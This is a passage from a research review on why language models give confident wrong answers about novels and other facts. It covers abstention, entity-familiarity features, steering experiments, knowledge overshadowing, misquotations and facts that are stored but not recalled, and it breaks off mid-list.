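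Memory nevertheless explained little of the model's success at attributing dialogue when it was given the text. The correlation between how often it gave the remembered name in a book and how accurately it attributed that book's dialogue was only 0.09 across all quotations, and 0.34 for lines where the narrator names the speaker. The model also named the right speaker 97.9% of the time in a novel that came out after its training data ended. A high score with the text supplied is therefore poor evidence of what a model could answer without it.

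### What the scores leave out

None of the closed-book scores above measures confident errors directly. Wang and colleagues told models to try their best to answer in a few words, and the grader could mark each answer only as correct or not correct. Du and colleagues likewise gave models no explicit way to decline in the closed-book test. A model that admitted it did not know would get the same score as one that invented a fact.

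GPT-4 failed to correctly answer 65.7% of the short-answer questions in NovelQA, but the published score doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions. If GPT-4 attempted every question, all of those failures were errors. If it instead declined 40% of the questions, it answered only 25.7% of all questions wrongly, which would be about 43% of the answers it gave.

Du and colleagues did separate errors from abstentions in another test, which gave models three short excerpts from the novel and let them reply that the excerpts were not enough. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini answered similar shares of questions correctly, 50.7% and 48.8%. But 24.3% of GPT-4.1's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 39.7% of GPT-4.1 mini's. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions and GPT-4.1 mini to about 32%. Researchers could run the closed-book test in the same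 way by changing only the instructions.

A reply that sounds like an abstention can be an error. When GPT-4 was given the text of Faulkner's *Light in August* and asked about Percy Grimm, who kills Joe Christmas, it replied that no such character appears in the novel. Grimm enters late in the book, so the researchers may have cut his chapters when they shortened the text to fit the model's limit. GPT-4 still stated as fact that he was absent from the whole novel, which it could not have established from the shortened text.

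The closed-book tests did not record the models' confidence. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues recorded it, but for a small model they were training to search a book. Late in training, that model marked only about 30–40% of its wrong answers as low-confidence.

One of that model's transcripts also contains an error that did not affect its score. While answering a question about *Beyond the Rocks*, a 1906 romance by Elinor Glyn, the model wrote in its notes that the author was Marie Corelli, another popular novelist of the period. The grader still marked its final answer, Paris, as correct, because graders only check a few words against an answer key.

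The largest gap in these benchmarks is that they do not compare a model's errors about each book with how much of that book it has memorized. Michel and colleagues made a similar comparison across 28 novels, but they gave the models the passages. A closed-book version would need novels ranging from almost fully memorized to unseen, with similarly difficult questions about each. It would also need to let models decline to answer and to record their confidence in each answer.

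## Why does recognizing a name make a model answer instead of declining?

A closed-book test that lets models decline would show how often they decline, but not why. Researchers have looked for the reason inside the models, mostly using questions about people, films, songs and cities. Their leading explanation is that a model tends to answer when it recognizes the name in a question and to decline when it does not. If so, a famous title could prompt an answer even when the model lacks the fact the question asks for.

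### From a name to an answer

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. In the proposed mechanism, early layers combine the tokens of a name, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", into a single representation. In the middle layers, some features of the internal state respond to familiar names and others to unfamiliar ones. A chat model tends to decline by default, but a familiar name suppresses this tendency. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then retrieve stored facts about the name and carry them to the point where the answer begins.

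Researchers find these features with sparse autoencoders. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild this state using only a few of its thousands of features at a time. Many of those features match a concept that people can name.

### Features for known and unknown names

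Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

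They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that separated the two groups well in all four categories. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often, as expected.

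The researchers then steered the model, which means adding a feature to its internal state as if the feature had responded strongly. When they added the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined to say where the famous basketball player LeBron James was born. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. When the researchers added the known-name feature, it described Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

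Across all the questions, the known-name feature made the model only slightly less likely to decline, while blocking the unknown-name feature throughout the model had a much larger effect. Steering had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The same features influence how the model retrieves facts. The attention heads that retrieve a film's director or a player's team normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to known names. Recognition therefore seems to affect both whether the model answers and how much information it can retrieve when it does.

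### A default tendency to decline

The evidence that declining is the default comes from work on a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested it with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", but when they put the same question to the assistant in a user's message, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

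The researchers mapped how features influenced one another and the model's first word. They found a group of "can't answer" features that the question-and-answer format appears to activate, whatever the question. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

They checked the map by changing the features in the model. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made Claude hedge with answers such as "Underspecified".

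Models can make this kind of error without being steered. The researchers asked Claude to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and a co-author of the study, Claude replied that it could not confidently name one. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined the Karpathy question too.

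Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, calls it a "misfire" when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, and the recognition wrongly switches off its default of declining to answer. But the model evidently did connect Karpathy with deep learning, which is why its wrong answer was so plausible. His case is therefore closer to that of a book the model has partly memorized.

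This is still a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they present are the successes. They also had to change features by large amounts to see interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

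### A familiar title and a missing fact

A model can wrongly answer instead of declining because it recognizes a name, while the question is about one particular fact. A model that recognizes Michael Jordan's name has nearly always learned that he played basketball, but one that recognizes the title of a partly memorized novel often hasn't learned the detail needed to answer.

Suppose a reader asks a model to name the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* in *Moby-Dick*. The correct answer is Bunger. The model should easily recognize such a famous title. If that recognition suppresses the default of declining, the model will answer whether or not it has stored the surgeon's name. Because it can also place the scene on a 19th-century whaling ship, it could give a believable name for a ship's surgeon that appears nowhere in the book.

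If the reader asks about an obscure novel the model has never seen, the model should still decline by default because it doesn't recognize the title. Misfires would therefore increase errors about the partly memorized book by raising the share of questions the model answers, without making each answer less accurate.

The wording of the question could also affect whether the model answers. It might decline "Who is Bunger?", which contains only an unfamiliar name, but "Who is Bunger in *Moby-Dick*?" adds a very familiar title. The experiments on single names do not show whether the familiar title would outweigh the unfamiliar name.

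They also provide little evidence about partial knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names if the model got some facts about them right, but too few for the names to count as known. These names are the closest equivalent to a half-remembered book. Discarding them made the features easier to find, but it leaves open how strongly the features respond to names the model knows only slightly.

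A model has some information about the particular question, not just the name. In cases where Gemma chose to answer, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, active just before the answer, that distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance. Yet this signal had not stopped Gemma from giving the wrong answers.

### Does this happen without steering?

Steering shows that a feature can cause a model to answer or decline, but not that it does so in ordinary use, because researchers usually push the feature far beyond the values it takes on normal text. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published for the smaller Gemma model have this effect in ordinary use.

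The original result held up. Steering with the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then set the feature to a high but naturally occurring value at only the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the extreme value that steering reaches raised abstention by 12 points.

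In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown names. Gemma declined questions about unknown names about 28 percentage points more often, and Llama 3.1 8B about 45 points more often. The researchers copied a feature's natural value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one to see how much of this gap it would reproduce, then copied values the other way to see how much of the gap would disappear. Besides the two published features, they tested a broader "familiarity direction", the average difference between a model's internal states for known and unknown names.

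| Signal | Share of the gap reproduced | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the two published features were too small to distinguish from zero. The broader direction had a larger effect, but it worked differently in each model. In Llama, it was nearly enough to produce the extra abstention, yet removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. So familiarity probably influences whether these models answer, but not through a single mechanism.

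Che and Li also ran a test close to the case of titles, asking the same question with a common name and a rare alias, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the model's whole internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. A familiar name does help the model find the facts, but not through this feature.

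### Newer models, and models that never decline

Steering also works on a newer and larger model. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked Google's Gemma-4-12B in Polish about well-known, obscure and invented athletes, 42 of each. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of questions about obscure and invented ones. Pushing its internal state toward "unfamiliar" made it decline every question about the well-known athletes. When pushed toward "familiar", it stopped declining questions about the other two groups and made up fluent biographies. Brzezinka notes that this does not prove that the model's natural familiarity signal drives its refusals, because the steering acted on every token of the answer as well as the question.

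How often the model declined depended on the kind of thing named as well as its familiarity. On a broader set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies. If the model treats novels more like cities than like people, it may rarely decline questions about them, even when the book is obscure.

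Three other models in the study, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names, and never declined. Yet Brzezinka could tell real names from invented ones using the models' internal states, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports much the same for the Polish Bielik models, which admitted ignorance only twice in 2,520 answers. A model can evidently have an internal signal that a name is familiar without that signal affecting whether it answers.

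Some models answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, concluded this about Qwen3-1.7B after asking it 784 questions. The model declined 147, all from a set about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question in that set named a year. Another 153 questions asked about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model got about two-thirds of these wrong and declined none.

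Kazei also steered the model away from declining. It then gave wrong answers to 23 of 30 questions it had previously declined, while 28 of 30 previously correct answers stayed correct. The new answers were mostly wrong because the model did not contain the missing facts.

Whether a model declines by default seems to depend on how developers train it to behave as an assistant. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, and Qwen3-1.7B declined about a third. Kazei points out that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions they had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar training.

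The misfire account can apply only to models that sometimes decline to answer. If a model answers every question, recognizing a title cannot make it answer more often, and partial memorization could reduce errors by supplying some of the right answers.

### Other influences on whether a model answers

Even when a model tends to decline, the tendency may be too weak to stop it from answering. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before the first word of the reply, the models still favored answering 27% of these questions on average. Components that push toward an answer act mostly in earlier layers, while those that push toward abstention act later and often fail to reverse the result. The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as what Melville's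 surgeon is called, so it is only indirect evidence about books.

A model can also decline a question it is able to answer. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27, but said it didn't know when told to act as a preschool student.

A model can also treat a name as familiar even if it has never seen it. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognize 14–20% of the invented names that researchers included as a check. A title that merely sounds like a real novel might therefore cause the same error as one the model partly remembers.

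Fame does not explain every error. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) examined questions about scientists in which one candidate was right and another wrong. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, and in one GPT setting the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. They should have made more if they simply favored famous names. The study attributes the errors to specific associations, such as the link between a scientist and an institution or award. These associations may affect which wrong answer a model gives more than whether it answers at all.

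## Why do details from other famous works intrude?

When a model has stored a detail only weakly, its wrong answer about that detail often comes from another famous work. Suppose again that a reader asks for the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* in *Moby-Dick*. The model gives some probability to many names. The probability of the right one, Bunger, depends on how well the model has learned the link between him and that ship, which few texts besides the novel mention. Other fictional ships' surgeons appear in far more text, so if that link is weak, one of their names can get the highest probability. Psychologists use the term "interference" for one memory disrupting the recall of a similar one, and it describes this kind of error well.

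### Wrong names from memorized books

Early evidence of interference comes from the 2023 name-restoring test, in which Chang and colleagues checked whether the models' wrong answers tended to be names from books they had memorized. They treated the 10% of books on which GPT-4 scored highest as memorized and the 10% on which it scored lowest as unmemorized. For each group, they listed the character names most closely tied to its books, making the lists equally long with no names in common. They then compared how often the wrong names given for the remaining books came from each list.

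When GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave wrong names, the names came from the memorized books more often than from the unmemorized ones. The published figures, 1.37 for GPT-4 and 1.34 for ChatGPT, are logarithms of the ratio between the two frequencies. If they are natural logarithms, names from the memorized books appeared about 3.9 and 3.8 times as often. When the researchers shuffled the names between the lists at random, a gap this large almost never appeared.

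This shows where wrong names tend to come from, but not how many errors it explains, because many wrong names may be on neither list. The prompt also required a guess, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would give such a name when it wasn't required to guess. A model that simply fell back on common names could also produce a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored lowest on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, so the unmemorized list may contain many names that are rare in English text generally.

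An intruding name can come from the same book as the passage. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on passages from 20 English novels, in the original and in translation. When the models failed to restore a missing name, 93% of their errors were wrong character names and only 0.1% were abstentions. Some of the wrong names belonged to other characters in the same book, and others matched the language of the passage, such as Spanish names in a Spanish translation. When the models failed to identify the book a passage came from, they named another popular book 61% of the time and abstained 39% of the time. Sometimes they got the author right and the title wrong, often by choosing the wrong *Harry Potter* novel.

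### When a more common answer takes over

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tried to predict how often this kind of error happens. They compared two sets of true statements that share most of their wording but lead to different answers. Overshadowing occurs when a model answers a question from the rarer set with the answer from the more common one, as if it had ignored the words that tell them apart. In one example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un.

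They define two quantities:

P (relative popularity) = number of statements in the common set ÷ number in the rare set

L (relative length) = tokens in the whole question ÷ tokens that distinguish it

The prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens by the paper's count, and only "singer" distinguishes it from a question about the country's famous people in general, so L is 7.

To measure the effect without false or ambiguous data, they trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, changing one at a time. They then divided the share of rare questions that got the common answer by the share of common questions the model answered correctly. This relative error rate, R, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P:

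R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. The relation with L has the same form. Doubling P therefore adds the same amount to the error rate whether it goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. (The line can't continue forever, since no model can give the common answer more than 100% of the time.)

The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and models tended to answer "Dubai" for all of them. The relation fitted to the random tokens predicted the error rates in these experiments to within 8% of their actual values on average. This is good evidence that an imbalance in true statements can cause errors by itself.

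The evidence from ordinary training data is much more limited. Zhang, Li and colleagues asked the open model OLMo 7B for lists of items that met two conditions, and counted how often the relevant combinations appeared in its training data. Female nurses appeared about 22 times as often as male nurses, and the model's list of "outstanding male nurses" included a woman. But they show only five such prompts and report no error rate.

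One example from a larger model is closer to the case of books. When asked who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. The two titles share a phrase, and the model gave the author whose name appears most often with that phrase.

### A surgeon from the wrong ship

The definitions also work for the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby*. Probably the best-known surgeon in sea fiction is Stephen Maturin, from Patrick O'Brian's long series of naval novels. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that connect the words "the surgeon aboard the" with Maturin and 10 that connect them with Bunger. P is then 100. (Both the numbers and the error are invented.)

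The question "Who is the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby*?" has eight words. Only "Samuel" and "Enderby" distinguish it from the same question about Maturin's ship, so L is 4, counting words instead of tokens. Adding "In this classic story of life at sea" to the start brings the question to 16 words and L to 8. This makes the wrong answer more likely because the added words fit O'Brian's novels just as well. If the question starts with "In *Moby-Dick*" instead, three of its ten words are distinctive and L falls to about 3.3.

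This may help explain why longer prefixes from *Beloved* enabled Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce more of the novel. Nearly all the extra text was specific to that book. On this account, a longer prompt helps only if the added text is specific to the right answer.

The stronger association can also come from the same novel. A model might write that the captain of the *Samuel Enderby* lost a leg, as Ahab did, when he actually lost an arm. Apart from the limb, the two facts differ only in the name of the ship or captain. For a partly memorized book, this kind of error may be more common than confusion with another work, because the book's main and minor characters share a setting and an author.

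P counts how often the shared words lead to an answer, not how famous that answer is in general. A very famous person with no connection to ships would be an unlikely wrong answer to the question about the surgeon. This may be one reason tests of fame alone give mixed results. The 2026 study of questions about scientists found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. But *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models lost about 6 to 7 points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions when every wrong option was more popular than the right one.

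Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that overshadowing increased with model size, but this doesn't imply that larger models make more errors about novels. They trained models of different sizes on the same small set of random sentences, whereas a larger model trained on ordinary text usually stores more of the rare details too. Srivastava and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 restored 8.5% of the missing names in their English test passages, while the 405-billion-weight version restored 33.1%.

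An overshadowed detail can still be in the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues developed a method that removes words from a question one at a time, finds the ones that have had too little influence on the model's answer, and gives more weight to answers that depend on them. On questions about when invented events happened, it raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method supplies no new facts, so the model must already have contained some information about the answers it had been getting wrong.

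### Misquotations learned from the training data

A model may misquote a line because it has accurately memorized other people's misquotation, though the error can look like interference from another work. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Darth Vader tells Luke Skywalker, "No, I am your father." Many people misquote this as "Luke, I am your father." If the wrong version appears in the training text more often than the real one, a model that memorizes its training text better will repeat the error more reliably.

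The line is among the 16 misquotation questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about things people commonly get wrong. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that an unmodified model gave the version with "Luke". When the researchers steered the model toward true answers, it dropped the extra word. The steering corrected only four of the 16 misquotation answers.

Not every model makes this mistake. In *Truth Forest* (2023), which tested a similar intervention, LLaMA 2-Chat answered "I am your father" before the intervention. Afterward, it said that Vader says nothing to Luke in the film, which is much further from the truth. These single answers from 2023 show that the error occurs, but not how common it is. They were also reported without counts of how often each version appeared in the models' training data.

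Models can also memorize widely repeated corrections. In examples from *REAL* (2025), the small Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B wrote that there was no evidence Einstein made the famous remark about insanity and repeating the same thing, and that Marie Antoinette did not actually say "Let them eat cake." But when it called another line a misquotation of Nietzsche, it supplied an "actual quote" of doubtful origin, apparently because it had learned how corrections are worded without learning the right quotation.

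A model may also confuse a famous book with other works that refer to it. Sherlock Holmes never says "Elementary, my dear Watson" in Conan Doyle's stories, but many films, jokes and articles give him the line. A model could reproduce the stories accurately and still give this line when a reader asks for one of Holmes's best-known sayings. An extraction test would not reveal the error, because it checks how well a model reproduces the book and not what else the model has memorized about it.

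### Errors that rewording can fix

If a model names the wrong surgeon, it may have no usable memory of Bunger, or it may have one that the question didn't bring out. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by asking the same question in other ways. It calls an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under at least one equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting, and a confabulation if the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt. If the model is never right but expresses doubt at least once, the paper counts the case as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination.

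The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the biblical setting well enough that they miss the wrong name. Kim and colleagues use this question to explain the term but did not ask the models to answer it.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on closed-book trivia and other short factual questions. They asked each question in up to 450 ways, combining up to 30 paraphrases with three instructions and five sampling settings. They then repeated the analysis with an added instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how they classified the questions that a model did not answer correctly in their original form.

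| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to admit doubt | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Inviting the models to express uncertainty reduced confabulations by almost 90%, and in nearly all of those cases the models said they were unsure instead. Much of the seemingly confident invention therefore happened because the models had not been given that option.

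One right answer is enough to classify a question as a semantic illusion, even if the model says "I don't know" to every other version. Adding an instruction therefore cannot make this group smaller. The table doesn't show how often models expressed doubt about these questions, so it isn't evidence that models are less likely to express doubt about semantic illusions.

Kim and colleagues also tested seven methods that detect errors from signs of uncertainty in a model's words or internal activity. With the answer-only instructions, the methods missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions on average. When the instructions invited models to admit doubt, few confabulations remained, and the methods missed 50% of them, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. These averages are rough because results varied widely between methods. The difference was clearer when Kim and colleagues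 used the methods to correct the errors they detected. With the answer-only instructions, the methods fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations.

A partly memorized book should produce both kinds of error. If the surgeon's name isn't stored in the weights, no rewording of the question will recover it, and the model will either confabulate or express doubt. If the name is stored but is weaker than competing names, a more specific question may recover it. A model that was never trained on the book will make only the first kind of error, apart from lucky guesses, so partial memorization should show up mainly as a larger share of the second kind, semantic illusions.

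The data are compatible with this prediction but do not test it. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how familiar the models were with the subject of each question, so we can't tell whether semantic illusions cluster around half-known subjects. The large share of semantic illusions they found does show that a wrong answer often doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. Even so, the right answers were hard to elicit. In the typical case, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama.

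Lucky guesses could also inflate the share of semantic illusions for some questions about books. A model that doesn't know which limb the *Samuel Enderby*'s captain lost has only a few plausible answers. Over hundreds of attempts, it might say "an arm" once, and the test would count the fact as known. The model is far less likely to guess the name of the ship's surgeon, "Bunger".

This scheme doesn't handle misquotations well. If a model has memorized only "Luke, I am your father", it will repeat the line however the prompt is worded, and the test will label the error a confabulation. Kim and colleagues suggest that confabulations arise because the relevant memory is missing or can't be retrieved. But this model would have a strong memory of the wrong text, so prompting it to express uncertainty might not help.

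## Can a model be wrong about something it has stored?

Kim and colleagues found that rewording the question corrected many wrong answers, which suggests that models often fail to produce facts they have stored. Other studies have measured how often this happens and looked for the cause inside the models.

### Storage and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately, using about 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the paragraph up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the paragraph.

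A fact counted as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly over eight attempts. Two of the questions followed the order in the article, such as which bassist helped form the band Love and Money. The other two reversed it, such as which band the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form. The table shows results for five of the 13 models. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

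| Model | Not stored | Stored, but not recalled even with reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% |

Most of the smallest model's failures came from facts it had not stored. Stronger models had fewer failures overall, and the strongest usually failed because they could not recall a fact they had stored. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures and nearly 90% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

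Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. But without reasoning, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. If novels follow the same pattern, a strong model may have stored the name of the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby* and still be unable to give it.

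That condition is far from certain. The researchers deliberately chose facts that models had probably seen in training, and a Wikipedia introduction covers much more prominent material than a late chapter of *Moby-Dick*. The storage test may also overstate how much strong models have stored, because they can sometimes work out a missing name from the rest of the paragraph.

Reasoning helped mainly when the fact was already stored. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Simply telling a model to think step by step was less reliable. It made the Gemma 3 models with 4 billion or more weights more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it consistently.

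### How a rival gets ahead

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examine the moment when a stored answer loses. Just before a model writes the first token of an answer, its last layer gives every possible token a score, called a logit. A higher score means a higher probability. Ruscio and Thompson define the selection margin as:

selection margin = score of the correct first token − score of its strongest rival

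If a wrong token scores higher than the correct one, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token will start with the wrong one. When a model chooses partly at random, the size of the gap also matters, because a wrong token that is only slightly ahead will often not be chosen.

A competing answer can have a higher score than the correct one before the question has any effect, because some tokens score high on average across many questions. These tend to be tokens that are common in ordinary text. Suppose a reader asks for the surgeon aboard the *Samuel Enderby*, and the two leading candidates are "Bunger" and "Stephen", the first name of Patrick O'Brian's naval surgeon. The scores below are invented, and for simplicity each name is a single token.

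| First token | Average score across questions | Added by this question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunger | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Stephen | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The question adds 2 more points to Bunger's score than to Stephen's, so the model has clearly stored something about Bunger. But Stephen started 3 points ahead, so Bunger's margin is −1 and the model answers "Stephen". If adding "In *Moby-Dick*" to the question raised Bunger's second number from 4 to 6 and left Stephen's unchanged, Bunger's margin would become +1 and the model would answer correctly.

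### Answers that researchers could decode

To see how often models make this kind of error, Ruscio and Thompson tested eight models on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, had 1 to 8 billion weights, and answered only 14–28% of the questions correctly. When a model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest, the researchers checked whether they could still decode that token from the model's middle layers. They counted it as decodable only if it scored higher there than wrong answers of the same kind.

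The researchers used three decoding methods. The logit lens, which applies the model's own final scoring step to an earlier layer, found the correct token in 23–42% of the failures, depending on the model. The other two methods require additional training and found it in 33–43% and 27–31%. A control version of the last method, trained on randomly chosen answers, still flagged 10–15% of failures, so some of these successes are probably false alarms. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of failures.

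The researchers then edited the model's final internal state to give the correct first token as much support as correct first tokens typically had in that model's successful answers. This made the correct token win in 83–92% of failures, while a random edit of the same size almost never did. Reducing the rival token's support instead made the correct token win in at most 8% of failures. The rival had the higher average score in about two-thirds or more of failures, as "Stephen" does in the example, but removing the part of the model's state associated with frequent tokens recovered at most 5.4% of the correct tokens. The failures therefore usually seem to come more from too little support for the right answer than from too much support for a common word.

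The decoding results are better evidence of storage than the edit's high success rate, which doesn't show that models had stored 83–92% of the answers they got wrong. The researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and a large enough edit could make the model favor a token whether or not it had learned the fact. Answers they could decode were, if anything, slightly harder to recover with the edit than other answers.

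Even with the edit, only 31–38% of the full answers were correct. The edit changed only the first token, and the model had to produce the rest on its own. The first token may also fit several answers. For example, a model pushed to begin with "Stephen" when the answer is Stephen Crane could continue with "King".

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper, which corrects an error in how the researchers calculated the final scores. The researchers had originally concluded that the edit almost never worked for Qwen2.5-3B. In the new version, which also uses different prompts, the edit works in 90.7% of that model's failures.

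Ruscio and Thompson repeated the tests on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Using the logit lens, they found the correct token in 27–33% of failures, much as before. The edit was less effective in small models, recovering 47.0% of first tokens in the smallest and 85.4% in the largest. In about half of the smallest model's failures, the correct token would still have trailed its rival even with the extra support.

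The clearest evidence of stored but unused facts comes from cases where a model answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in a slightly different one, such as "Question:" and "Answer:" instead of "Q:" and "A:". The researchers found 18 to 45 such cases in each of the original eight models. They copied the model's internal state from the successful version into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers. This recovered the correct first token in 56–89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question recovered it in at most 12%, so the copied state must have carried information about the particular fact.

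### Confident errors about known facts

A small negative margin suggests that the model is close to giving the right answer and perhaps has low certainty in the wrong one. But a model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty about a fact it normally gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) looked for such errors using two sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

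In both studies, each model first answered each question six times, after three example questions with answers. A model counted as knowing the fact only if all six answers were right. In *HACK*, the three models tested knew about 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31–35% of those in Natural Questions. The models usually got either all six attempts right or none.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described two students who only needed to pass a test. In *HACK*, 4–14% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The new prompts also included only one example question instead of three,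 so the introductions may not have caused all the changes.

To check whether these errors involved stored facts, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues steered the models' internal states toward those of correct answers. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help mainly when the model has already stored the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors about known facts, compared with 5–7% of the errors about facts the models had not given in any of six attempts.

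The researchers measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
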